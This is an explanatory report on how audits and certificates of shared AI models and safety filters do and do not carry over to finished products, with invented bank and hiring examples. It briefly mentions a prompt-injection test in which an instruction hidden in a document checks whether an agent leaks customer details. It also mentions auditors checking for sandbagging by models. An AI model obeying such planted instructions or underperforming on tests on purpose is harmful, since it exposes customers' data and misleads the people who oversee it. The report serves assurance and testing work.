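# Audits and certifications of AI models and safety tools shared by many products

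## What is a shared AI component, and who approves it?

A shared AI component is an AI model, software library or safety tool that companies other than its maker build into their own products. The finished product is the system people use, such as a tool that sorts job applications, and it combines one or more components for a stated use. A component's maker may offer an audit report or certificate as evidence that the component is safe, secure or lawful. Companies that build on the component may want to use that document instead of doing their own check, which is usually called reliance. Whether reliance is sound depends on what the assessor examined, which may be much narrower than the finished product.

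Sharing is common because few organisations can build an advanced model themselves. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) notes that training takes data, computing power and scarce expertise, while plugging in someone else's model costs little by comparison. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough sense of the scale. Starting from 36 large model providers, the researchers collected over 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026 and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. That count falls to 4,520 without organisations that hardly appear in the data. It also includes investors and chipmakers, and misses private deals.

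### Four kinds of shared component

The first kind is a model that customers use over the internet. The product maker's software sends text to the provider's API (application programming interface, a fixed format in which one program makes requests of another), and the provider's computers run the model and return an answer. According to Cobbe and colleagues, customers usually pay per request, smaller ones sign a standard contract, and the provider makes few checks, if any, on who its customers are or what they intend. Because the model stays on the provider's machines, customers can send it questions and read the answers, but they cannot inspect its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. Auditors call this black-box access. The provider can change or withdraw the model while other companies' products are running on it.

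Some makers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. A product maker can then run its own copy and keep that copy unchanged indefinitely. It can also fine-tune the copy, which means training it further on a small set of its own examples. The product then contains a model that the original maker has never seen.

A software library is prewritten code that programmers call from their own programs. In AI products, libraries load models, split long documents into pieces and pass a model's requests to other tools. If a library's maker publishes its code, anyone can read it line by line, which isn't possible with a model's weights.

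The last kind is the safety filter, a model or program that checks the inputs or outputs of another AI system and blocks or flags some of them. Many filters are models, so they may also be hosted or downloadable. A typical filter scores each piece of text and blocks any that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text, and the right balance for a children's homework helper would suit a hospital poorly. Two products can therefore use the same filter and block quite different things.

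### From the component maker to the person affected

This report uses an invented example throughout. One company, the model maker, offers a language model and a safety filter over the internet. A second company, the screening firm, builds both into a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, which it sells to employers. A bank builds the same model and filter into the chat window on its website, where customers ask about cards, loans and suspicious payments.

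Under EU law, the provider of an AI system is the party that puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the party that uses it. The screening firm is the provider of the screening tool, and each employer is a deployer. The bank is both because it builds its chat for its own use. The language model is a general-purpose AI model, which means it can do many different tasks and companies can build it into many kinds of system.

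| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training data, weights, its own test results, and customers' requests so far as contracts allow | The model, the filter, the terms of service | What an employer does with a ranking |
| Screening firm | Its own code and instructions, the answers that come back | Its instructions, the ranking rules, the choice of model | Weights, training data, other companies' instructions |
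| Employer | The ranked list, its own hiring records | The job description, the cut-off score, whether a person reads the rejected applications | How the model works, and perhaps whose model it is |
| Applicant | The decision | The application | Nearly everything else |

Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each party can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. *Position is Power* (2025) describes this problem with system prompts, which are standing instructions given to a language model before the user's text. Every organisation along the chain can add one, each sees only its own, and each addition can significantly alter what the model does. If the screening tool begins to rank applicants oddly, the cause may be an instruction that the screening firm has never read.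 *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) also describes AI supply chains that are growing more complex, with little documentation of who depends on whom.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation using an AI system may never learn of a risk. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and may stay hidden until the system is used. In that last case, an assessor who examines one component at a time will find no fault.

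A straight line from maker to applicant is a simplification. Cen and colleagues prefer to describe a network, because an organisation can be a supplier in one relationship and a customer in another, and data from users often flows back to improve the original model.

### Audits, certificates and the bodies that issue them

The terms used for approval are older than the current AI industry and developed around manufactured goods. Their main reference is *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard published by ISO and IEC, two international technical standards bodies. The broadest term, conformity assessment, means demonstrating that something meets stated requirements, though the demonstration can fail. When the requirements are legal, the law determines whether the maker or an outside body carries out the procedure.

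An audit is one way of doing it. The auditor gathers information about an organisation or system, evaluates it objectively against criteria fixed beforehand, and writes a report. The word "audit" doesn't specify who did the work. ISO/IEC distinguish first-party work, done by the maker; second-party work, done by someone with a user's interest, such as a buyer who inspects a supplier; and third-party work, done by someone independent of both. A consultant who runs an internal audit under the company's control still counts as first-party. So when the model maker tells the bank that "outside experts" have audited its filter, the bank should ask who controlled them.

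Attestation follows the examination. Someone reviews the results, decides that they show the requirements are met, and issues a statement. An attestation report is the document containing this statement. Independent accountants issue many of the reports that technology buyers see, usually about how a supplier protects data. A first-party attestation is a declaration, while a third-party attestation is a certification, a formal statement by an independent body that something meets a standard, valid for a stated scope and period. ISO/IEC note that such a statement does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

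Certificates come from certification bodies, many of them private companies. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Accreditation is official recognition by an accreditation body that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. Sources do not fully agree on whether a certifier needs it. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body, says that only accredited bodies may certify. ISO tells buyers that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. Buyers therefore have to check the certifier as well as the certificate.

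Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has managed the arrangements by which countries recognise each other's accreditations. *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". This principle applies to assessors, so it gives the bank a reason to trust a foreign laboratory's competence but not to assume that the filter the laboratory tested suits a bank.

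A notified body is an outside assessor that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under EU law. Some high-risk AI systems must be assessed by a notified body, while providers of others may declare conformity themselves.

### Organisation, component and finished product

An assessor can approve an organisation's way of working, a component, or a finished product for a stated use. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) bases its scheme on this division, with governance, model and application audits. Accreditation bodies make similar distinctions. Kuch and Kirmes assign audits to the organisation; testing, inspection and validation to the model; and certification with continuing surveillance to the whole AI system.

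Suppose the model maker holds a certificate for its working practices. An auditor has read its procedures, interviewed its staff, and confirmed that a named person signs off each release and that someone follows up complaints. Mökander and colleagues would also have the auditor establish a record of how the model was developed. The screening firm can learn from these checks that its supplier is well organized, but not how often the filter misses abusive text. A well-organized company can release a weak filter, document the weakness properly and keep its certificate.

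A laboratory could also test the component itself. Mökander and colleagues propose examining at least four properties: performance across many tasks, robustness to unexpected input, resistance to attempts to extract the training data, and truthfulness. They concede that testing a model without a specific use in mind is hard. An assessor can examine features that don't depend on use, such as the completeness of the training data, or can test the model on many possible uses and weight the results, which means guessing how customers will use it.

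Suppose the laboratory correctly finds that the filter stops 98 of every 100 requests for help with a crime. This figure hardly matters for the screening tool, because job applications seldom contain such requests. The risk there is that the tool ranks a qualified applicant low, perhaps because of a gap in her work history, and the filter would not catch that. In the bank's chat, the filter could do harm even while working much as the laboratory found. A customer who writes that a caller has just talked him into giving away his card number is describing a crime, and the filter may block his message.

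An assessment of the finished product comes closest to testing what the applicant experiences. For example, an assessor might approve the screening tool for ranking applicants for shop jobs, in English, with a person reading every rejected application. The bank cannot rely on this approval for its chat, and neither can an employer who uses the tool to hire nurses without a person reading the rejected applications. If the assessor saw only the model's answers, the approval also doesn't show how carefully the model maker will prepare its next release.

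A single risk can fall under more than one of these approvals. Mökander and colleagues use privacy as an example. A model audit can check whether an attacker can extract names and social security numbers from a model's training data, and one good test for this requires both the model and the data. Only an application audit can establish whether a product correctly infers something sensitive about the person using it. They conclude that all three audits are necessary and give real assurance only when the results of each feed into the others. They leave out audits of how the product makers run their own organisations because there are too many makers for this to be practical. That is understandable, but how careful the screening firm is surely matters to the applicant too.

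Kuch and Kirmes put more weight on the organisation. They argue that nobody has yet standardised the measures of bias or robustness that a laboratory would need to test complex models, so assessors must work indirectly, and certification of the management system is the only "trust anchor" available. That certification supports trust in a model only to the extent that good procedures lead to good models, and Kuch and Kirmes do not measure how far they do.

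### Approving a component once

The simplest argument for approving a shared component once is that it saves time. Suppose that 200 products contain the same model and that a full assessment of each would take 50 days, with 40 spent on the model and 10 on the rest of the product. Separate assessments would take 200 × 50 = 10,000 days. Assessing the model once and then the rest of each product would take 40 + 200 × 10 = 2,040 days. If the model took 10 days and the rest of each product took 40, the total would be 8,010 days. The saving depends on how much of the work is common to all 200 products, and disagreements about reuse are often about that amount. Reuse also carries a risk that this calculation omits, because a mistake in the shared assessment affects every product.

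Another argument for using outside assessors is that a small employer has no one who can test a language model. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites this lack of in-house capability. It counts over 524 companies in the United Kingdom's AI assurance market, though independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of that market.

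The argument from access seems to me stronger than either, though it applies mainly to hosted models.

Only the model maker can give an assessor access to its training records, weights and staff, and it will not do so separately for each of 200 customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes giving independent auditors deep, secure access to the companies that develop the most capable models, so that businesses and government agencies can use a shared assessment instead of each attempting their own. The paper adds that an audit of a company that builds on another company's model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model. Several contributors have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, but the argument about access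 does not depend on that interest.

The doubt about component assessments is that harm depends on how a component is used, which its assessor does not know. Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They warn of "abstraction error", the mistake of treating an examination of one part as enough to judge the whole, and call for separate assessments of how systems act in particular high-risk settings. Cobbe and colleagues go further, arguing that providers cannot foresee their customers' many and changing uses, and customers cannot examine how the provider built the model, so in many cases no one knows enough about both the model and its uses to assess the risk reliably. If they are right, assessing both the component and the product may still not be enough to judge the risk, unless the two assessors can share what they know.

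Policymakers have not settled on one answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes current proposals that range from audits of particular uses to independent bodies that certify models against specific claims. Audits of a particular use can also be inadequate. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, which are finished products with a known use, but the Center reports that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

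## What does a certificate or audit report cover?

Suppose the bank asks the model maker for evidence that its language model and safety filter are safe, and the model maker sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. Both may be genuine and up to date, but neither has to include any measurement of how often the filter blocks the wrong message. The certificate covers how the company runs its AI work, and the report covers how it protects a service and the data in it. To know what it can conclude from them, the bank has to find out what each assessor examined and left out, against which requirements, and over what period.

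### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to direct its work. The organisation first decides which of its activities the system will cover. It then assesses the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people, and chooses controls, which are measures to limit those risks. An annex lists 38 controls for areas such as data quality, event logs and supplier relations. An organisation may leave some of them out, but it must explain why in a document called the statement of applicability.

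The certifier reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records, but would not normally repeat the company's own tests. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

People who write such standards disagree about how much this helps a buyer. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a working draft for people who design AI certification schemes, reports that some commenters thought the strongest evidence would combine a certificate for the AI system with one for the organisation's management system. Others did not want schemes to rely on management systems at all, because the organisation defines its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and the result may fall short of what other people would accept.

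That objection is strong for a buyer choosing a filter today. The bank may not tolerate missing a fifth of abusive messages in Polish even if the model maker does, and the certificate won't settle that disagreement. The management system matters more for later releases, which a test of the current filter cannot cover.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for management-system certifiers, mainly about what auditors must know and how long an audit should take. A buyer can ask whether the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The general rules also forbid companies from putting a management-system mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. The model maker may therefore say that its management system is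 certified, but it may not sell an "ISO 42001 certified filter".

The bank should also check which part of the company the certificate covers. A large company can have the division that makes its speech software certified and leave out the one that makes its filter, and its website may show the same logo whether or not the filter division is covered.

### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report covers a company that provides a service to other companies, such as running a model for them, and the controls that protect the service. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria. Licensed independent accountants use them to assess controls over organisations' information systems, as Umesh explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026). The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality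 and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add any of the others.

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion, so the phrase "SOC 2 certified" is imprecise. The opinion can be partly or wholly unfavourable, and even a favourable report may list controls that failed in some of the cases the accountant tested. A badge on a website doesn't show any of this, so buyers should ask for the full report, which companies usually share under a confidentiality agreement.

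In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. Suppose the model maker has a rule to cancel departing employees' access within one day. For Type 1, the accountant checks that the rule and the means of carrying it out exist. For Type 2, the accountant might also take 25 people who left during the period and look up when each lost access. If four of them could still log in a week after leaving, only the Type 2 report would show it. Neither type covers what happened after its date or period.

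The report may not cover much of what protects the bank's data. The model maker probably rents computers from a cloud company, and it can include that company's controls in the examination or leave them out. Accountants call leaving them out the carve-out method. The report then describes the kind of service the cloud company provides and the controls the model maker assumes it has, but the accountant does not test those controls. In that case, the bank would need the cloud company's own report and would have to check that the periods covered by the two reports overlap.

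Other controls are the customer's job. A SOC 2 report usually lists them as complementary user entity controls, which the customer must carry out for the supplier's controls to achieve their purpose. For a hosted model, the list might require customers to keep their access keys secret and to remove the accounts of their own former staff. If the bank leaves its key in a public code repository, a stranger can use the service in its name, despite the accountant's favourable opinion of the model maker. These customer controls are an example of assumptions of use, the conditions that a product maker has to meet for a component's approval to hold in its product.

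A SOC 2 report therefore supports a conclusion such as "this company controlled access to its servers during these nine months", but not one about whether the model's answers are true or whether the screening tool ranks applicants fairly. The AICPA is revising the criteria, and comments are due by 15 January 2027 (*AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). It has separately proposed changes to how a company must describe its system in the report (*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). Buyers comparing reports over the next few years will need to check which edition of the criteria the accountant used.

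### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

AIUC-1 comes closer to examining behaviour. It is a standard for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending messages or changing records as well as answering questions. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also works on insurance for AI agents. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Assessors check policies and test the agent itself, for instance by hiding an instruction in a document to see whether the agent obeys it and discloses a customer's details.

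In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 certification together. The two organisations call this the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). That is the sellers' description, but the pairing makes sense because a SOC 2 examination does not cover how an agent behaves. The offering includes technical retesting every quarter, according to Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), who runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells AI assurance.

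AIUC-1 treats the underlying language model largely as something the agent's maker has bought. The maker has to look into the model provider's data handling and security, and the assessor runs technical tests on the model only through the agent. Suppose the bank's chat could also freeze a card, and an assessor found that it never froze the wrong one in 500 attempts. That result would depend on the bank's instructions, the filter and the software that looks up the card, as well as on the model, so a second bank using the same model with different instructions could not rely on it.

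Quarterly retests help when the model maker changes a hosted model without the bank noticing, a problem that a yearly audit handles badly. A retest could detect the effect on the agent, though possibly almost three months late, and only if the test covered the behaviour that changed.

Existing certificates show the difference between certifying an agent and certifying a component. BlackLine, which sells finance software, said it was the first platform of its kind with AI agents to earn the AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The certificate is evidence about BlackLine's platform, not about other companies' agents that run on the same model. Accounting firms are also becoming assessors, and Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had become fully accredited for AIUC-1 assessments. "Accredited" can mean that a national accreditation body has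 checked the firm or that the scheme's owner has approved it, so a buyer should ask which applies.

### AI Assurance Levels

Some outside assessors examine both the model and the company behind it. A buyer can trust their conclusions more when the assessors had more time and access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, but not necessarily a better company, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

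| Level | Time | What the auditor may see | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements by the company | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; records of incidents and decisions; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
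| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights; training data; internal messages about safety; any system or decision the auditor asks about | Sophisticated deception, weaknesses shared by the whole industry |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the computing hardware and inspections at short notice, by several separate teams | In principle, no deception large enough to matter |

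At AAL-1, the auditor mostly questions the model from outside. This typically includes private tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, and limited red-teaming (trying to make the model misbehave). Because the company can switch off its filters for the auditor, the auditor can compare what the model refuses by itself with what the filters block. The bank would find that comparison useful and probably couldn't make it alone. But the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries' standards would not count this work as an audit.

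An AAL-2 auditor can repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether it reported only the favorable results. Interviews show how staff make decisions in practice, which may differ from the written procedure. The auditor can also look for sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it could. These methods are good at finding negligence but less likely to find fraud, because the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone and that the sampled areas are typical.

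In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as already achievable, with early pilots complete, and projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. It projected that AAL-3 would follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, both with much uncertainty. It recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The levels are only a proposal, so a buyer who hears that a model passed "an AAL-2 audit" should ask who decided that the audit met that level.

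In a typical AAL-1 conclusion, the auditor would report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding is of little use to the screening firm. It may also not stay valid for long, because Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them fail.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of checks on their most capable models. Each company must monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team must check that this monitoring works. An independent external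 auditor or evaluator must assess whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board must receive reports from the people in the other three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord creates no legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the requirements for outside assessments are broad and that no means of enforcement has been announced. Desai points out that the accord also doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, all of which a buyer would want to know. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm to examine a few controls that the firm had helped design, then publish its favourable report. Desai is right about these omissions,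 though Desai's firm would probably gain from stricter rules about who qualifies.

Evaluators had already suggested how to fill part of it. Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outsiders who work inside AI companies. They asked that AI companies not own, govern or have other significant business with the evaluating organisation, and that no payment depend on its findings. They also wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose their methods and access. A bank reading an audit summary could use these conditions as a checklist. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further by having licensed bodies assess the largest developers' safety frameworks and their governance.

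In December the six companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The order of the dates is odd, because an auditor needs criteria to audit against, and some of these may not exist until a month after the auditor starts. In early 2027, a model maker's statement that it "has an external auditor under the White House accord" will therefore show only that it has hired an auditor, not that the auditor has reached any conclusion.

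### Age-estimation software and safety filters

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, certifies, for example, software that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face. As with a safety filter, the software gives a number, and the product maker chooses the threshold at which to let someone through. To interpret any error figure on such a certificate, a buyer needs to know whose faces the assessor used, what the photographs were like, and what the threshold was.

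The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not certify age-estimation software, but it does test it publicly. Its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024) tested six programs on about 11.5 million photographs from government databases, including visa photographs, police photographs and webcam pictures from border crossings. On visa photographs, the mean absolute error (the average gap between estimated and true age) had fallen to 3.1 years from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. A program may also be less accurate for a teenager holding a phone in a dark bedroom than it is on visa photographs.

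A shop can't tell from a program's average error alone how many children will get through. If the program's errors followed a bell curve around the true age, with an average size of 3.1 years, about 40% of customers aged exactly 17 would appear to be 18 or over. If the shop instead asked for a document from everyone who appeared to be under 25, only about 2% of those 17-year-olds would get through without one, but about 90% of 20-year-olds would have to show one. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors vary with age and don't follow such a neat curve. But they show that a certificate for a threshold of 25 doesn't support using the same software with a threshold of 18.

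Certification is less developed for language-model filters. None of ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2, AIUC-1 and the AI Assurance Levels provides a certificate for a safety filter on its own. An AIUC-1 assessor may test a filter as part of an agent, and an AAL-1 auditor may switch one on and off, but both draw conclusions about the larger system. ISO/IEC's draft guidance allows schemes that assess single components, and a smaller or national scheme for filters may exist, so a buyer offered a "certified filter" should ask for the scheme's name and a copy of its requirements.

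Such a scheme would be harder to design than one for age estimation. Every person in an age test has a date of birth, so the assessor can tell whether the software was wrong. Whether a message is harmful often depends on who is writing and why, as with the customer who describes a fraud to report it. Two laboratories could label the same messages differently, both with defensible reasons, and report different error rates for the same filter. A useful certificate would need to specify at least the definition of harm, the languages and the threshold used, and how often the filter flags harmless messages and misses harmful ones.

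### A sample scope statement, line by line

ISO/IEC's draft lists what a certificate for an AI system can contain, including the edition of the requirements, the system's identity, its intended and excluded uses, and the dates. The invented certificate below, for the model maker's filter, follows that list and adds the settings and test results, which the list omits but a buyer can hardly do without.

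| Line | Wording | How the bank should read it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Example Filter Scheme, edition of March 2026 | The bank needs a copy, because the scheme's definition of "harmful" may differ from its own |
| Object | Safety filter, version 3.2, hosted by the model maker | The language model and all other versions of the filter are outside the certificate |
| Setting | Blocks text that scores 0.80 or more | At a threshold of 0.60, the results below no longer apply |
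| Intended use | Requests typed by adults into a general-purpose chat, in English | The bank's English chat is close to this, but its Spanish chat is outside |
| Excluded uses | Medical advice; users under 18 | Banking is not on this list, but the laboratory has not approved it either |
| Test | 2,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, which the laboratory wrote; 1 to 26 June 2026 | The bank should ask how many of the harmless requests mentioned fraud or theft |
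| Result | Blocked 98% of harmful and 1% of harmless requests | 40 harmful requests got through, and the filter stopped 50 harmless ones |
| Left out | Customers' own instructions; the model maker's cloud supplier | Nobody tested the filter with the bank's system prompt |
| Issuer | Example Laboratory, accredited for software testing | The accreditation may not extend to tests of AI filters |
| Dates | Issued 10 July 2026; next check due 10 January 2027; expires 9 July 2027 | After 10 January, the bank should ask whether the check took place |

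The line on the test deserves the most attention. If none of the 5,000 harmless requests came from someone reporting a stolen card, the bank can learn very little from the 1% figure about how often the filter would stop those customers, however carefully the laboratory worked. To find out, the bank could take 200 such messages from its records, remove the names, and run them through version 3.2 at the threshold it plans to use. If the filter stopped 30 of them, its error rate would be 15% for the customers the bank most needs to hear from, even though the certificate was accurate.

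The screening firm should stop at the intended use, since a job application is not a request typed into a chat.

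## Does a result for the component hold in the finished product?

Nobody tested the filter inside the bank's chat, so the 98% on its certificate may not hold there. A product maker changes everything around a component and often changes the component as well. Test results vary widely in how well they hold up after such changes.

### Properties of the model and of the product

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use it. One of its examples is phishing, where a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful website. The text of the email may be harmless, with just a deadline and a request to click on a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes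 a phishing email would be to have it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is wrong legal or medical advice, and that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

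Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes skill. The reply is modest, and Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions already concede part of it. Dangerous knowledge is a harder case for their position. If a model can explain how to make a virus more infectious, that knowledge is in its weights and goes into every product built on it. The bank's filter may keep customers from reaching it, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, sorts controls into those on training data, the weights, and the surrounding system. The first two operate before any product exists, so an assessor can check them only on the model.

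Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such information was already on the internet, and that the hard parts of making a biological weapon were obtaining materials and working safely in a laboratory. This claim depends on how much a model adds to what people can already do, so it needs checking again for each stronger model. Their proposal to use red-teaming as an early warning of new abilities would require much the same tests. Their argument about who should get the knowledge is stronger, because the same answer may help a vaccine researcher, and the model can't always identify who is asking.

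| Property | Where to test it | What the product maker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that would help someone make a weapon | The model, with its filters off | Who can reach the knowledge, and which tools add to it |
| Personal data or copyrighted text memorised in training | The model | Whether a filter catches the text on its way out |
| Refusal of plainly harmful requests | The model, and again after any change to it | The weights, the instructions, the filter |
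| Help with phishing or cheating at school | The product, and the places where the harm occurs | Which users it accepts, and what it records about them |
| Unfair rankings, wrongful refusals, wrong actions | The product | Almost everything |

For dangerous knowledge, a positive finding carries over to the product better than a negative one. If the laboratory finds that the model contains knowledge of how to make a nerve agent, every product maker should assume that its product contains it too. But a product with a search tool or extra training might supply such knowledge even if the laboratory found none in the model.

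### Fine-tuning

Product makers can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two fairly small downloadable models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of ordinary questions and answers, with anything about safety removed. They gave each model 440 unsafe instructions and measured the share it carried out. Fine-tuning raised that share substantially for both models and both collections.

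The researchers also repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one version of the Llama model carried out 73% of the unsafe instructions and another 82%. A product maker that tested one version before adding a safeguard and another version afterwards could mistake this nine-point difference for the safeguard's effect.

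Fraser and colleagues then had the Llama model write its own answers to the same questions and fine-tuned it on those. The resulting model carried out far fewer unsafe instructions than the versions trained on answers written by people. The loss of safety therefore seems to come mostly from the new content rather than the process of training. This is a problem for product makers, who usually fine-tune a model to add new content.

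The bank might fine-tune a model on its old customer conversations. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes a similar case, in which researchers trained several downloadable models on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support. The models gave a strong refusal to 42.6% of unsafe requests on average before the training, and to fewer than 10% afterwards. The damage was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal information.

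Results for medical models are more mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares two Qwen3 models with versions that another developer fine-tuned for medicine. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the model it came from, while three others were less safe. Some of the reported differences are too small to rely on. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical model gave biased judgments on 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's background, and the original model did so on 6. If the two models were equally prone to bias, a gap that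 large would turn up about one time in nine.

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, with tests of 100 models, including widely used medical and legal versions. Many of the models improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. This is more troublesome for a buyer than a steady decline would be. If fine-tuning always lowered scores by ten points, the buyer could subtract ten from the original result. Because the changes vary, the buyer has to test the fine-tuned model with questions from the buyer's own field.

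### Compression

A company that runs its own copy of a model can save money by quantizing it, which means storing each weight with fewer binary digits (bits). The quantized copy needs less memory and may score almost as well on a general test. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested whether quantizing a model makes it more biased. They ran three small models at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits on 12,148 questions about people of different ages, sexes, races, religions and incomes. None of the questions contained enough information to answer it, so the right answer was always "unknown". For example, a question might describe an old man and a young man and ask which of them is bad with computers. Each version of each model answered every question five times, for 911,100 answers in all.

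The researchers counted the questions for which the full model had never given the stereotyped answer but the compressed model gave it at least once.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

This count is a little high because it starts from questions with no stereotyped answers, so chance variation between runs can only raise it. But chance can't explain much of the 3-bit column, because it would affect the 8-bit versions too, and their figures are all below 1%. Over all questions and all three models, the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, while the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

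Engineers often judge a compressed model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 2.8% at 4 bits, so an engineer who checked only perplexity would probably have approved the compressed version, even though it gave stereotyped answers to one in 18 of the questions the original had handled well. The screening firm could approve a copy on the same basis after compressing it to save on computers, and its supplier's bias tests would not have covered that copy.

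### Instructions and tools

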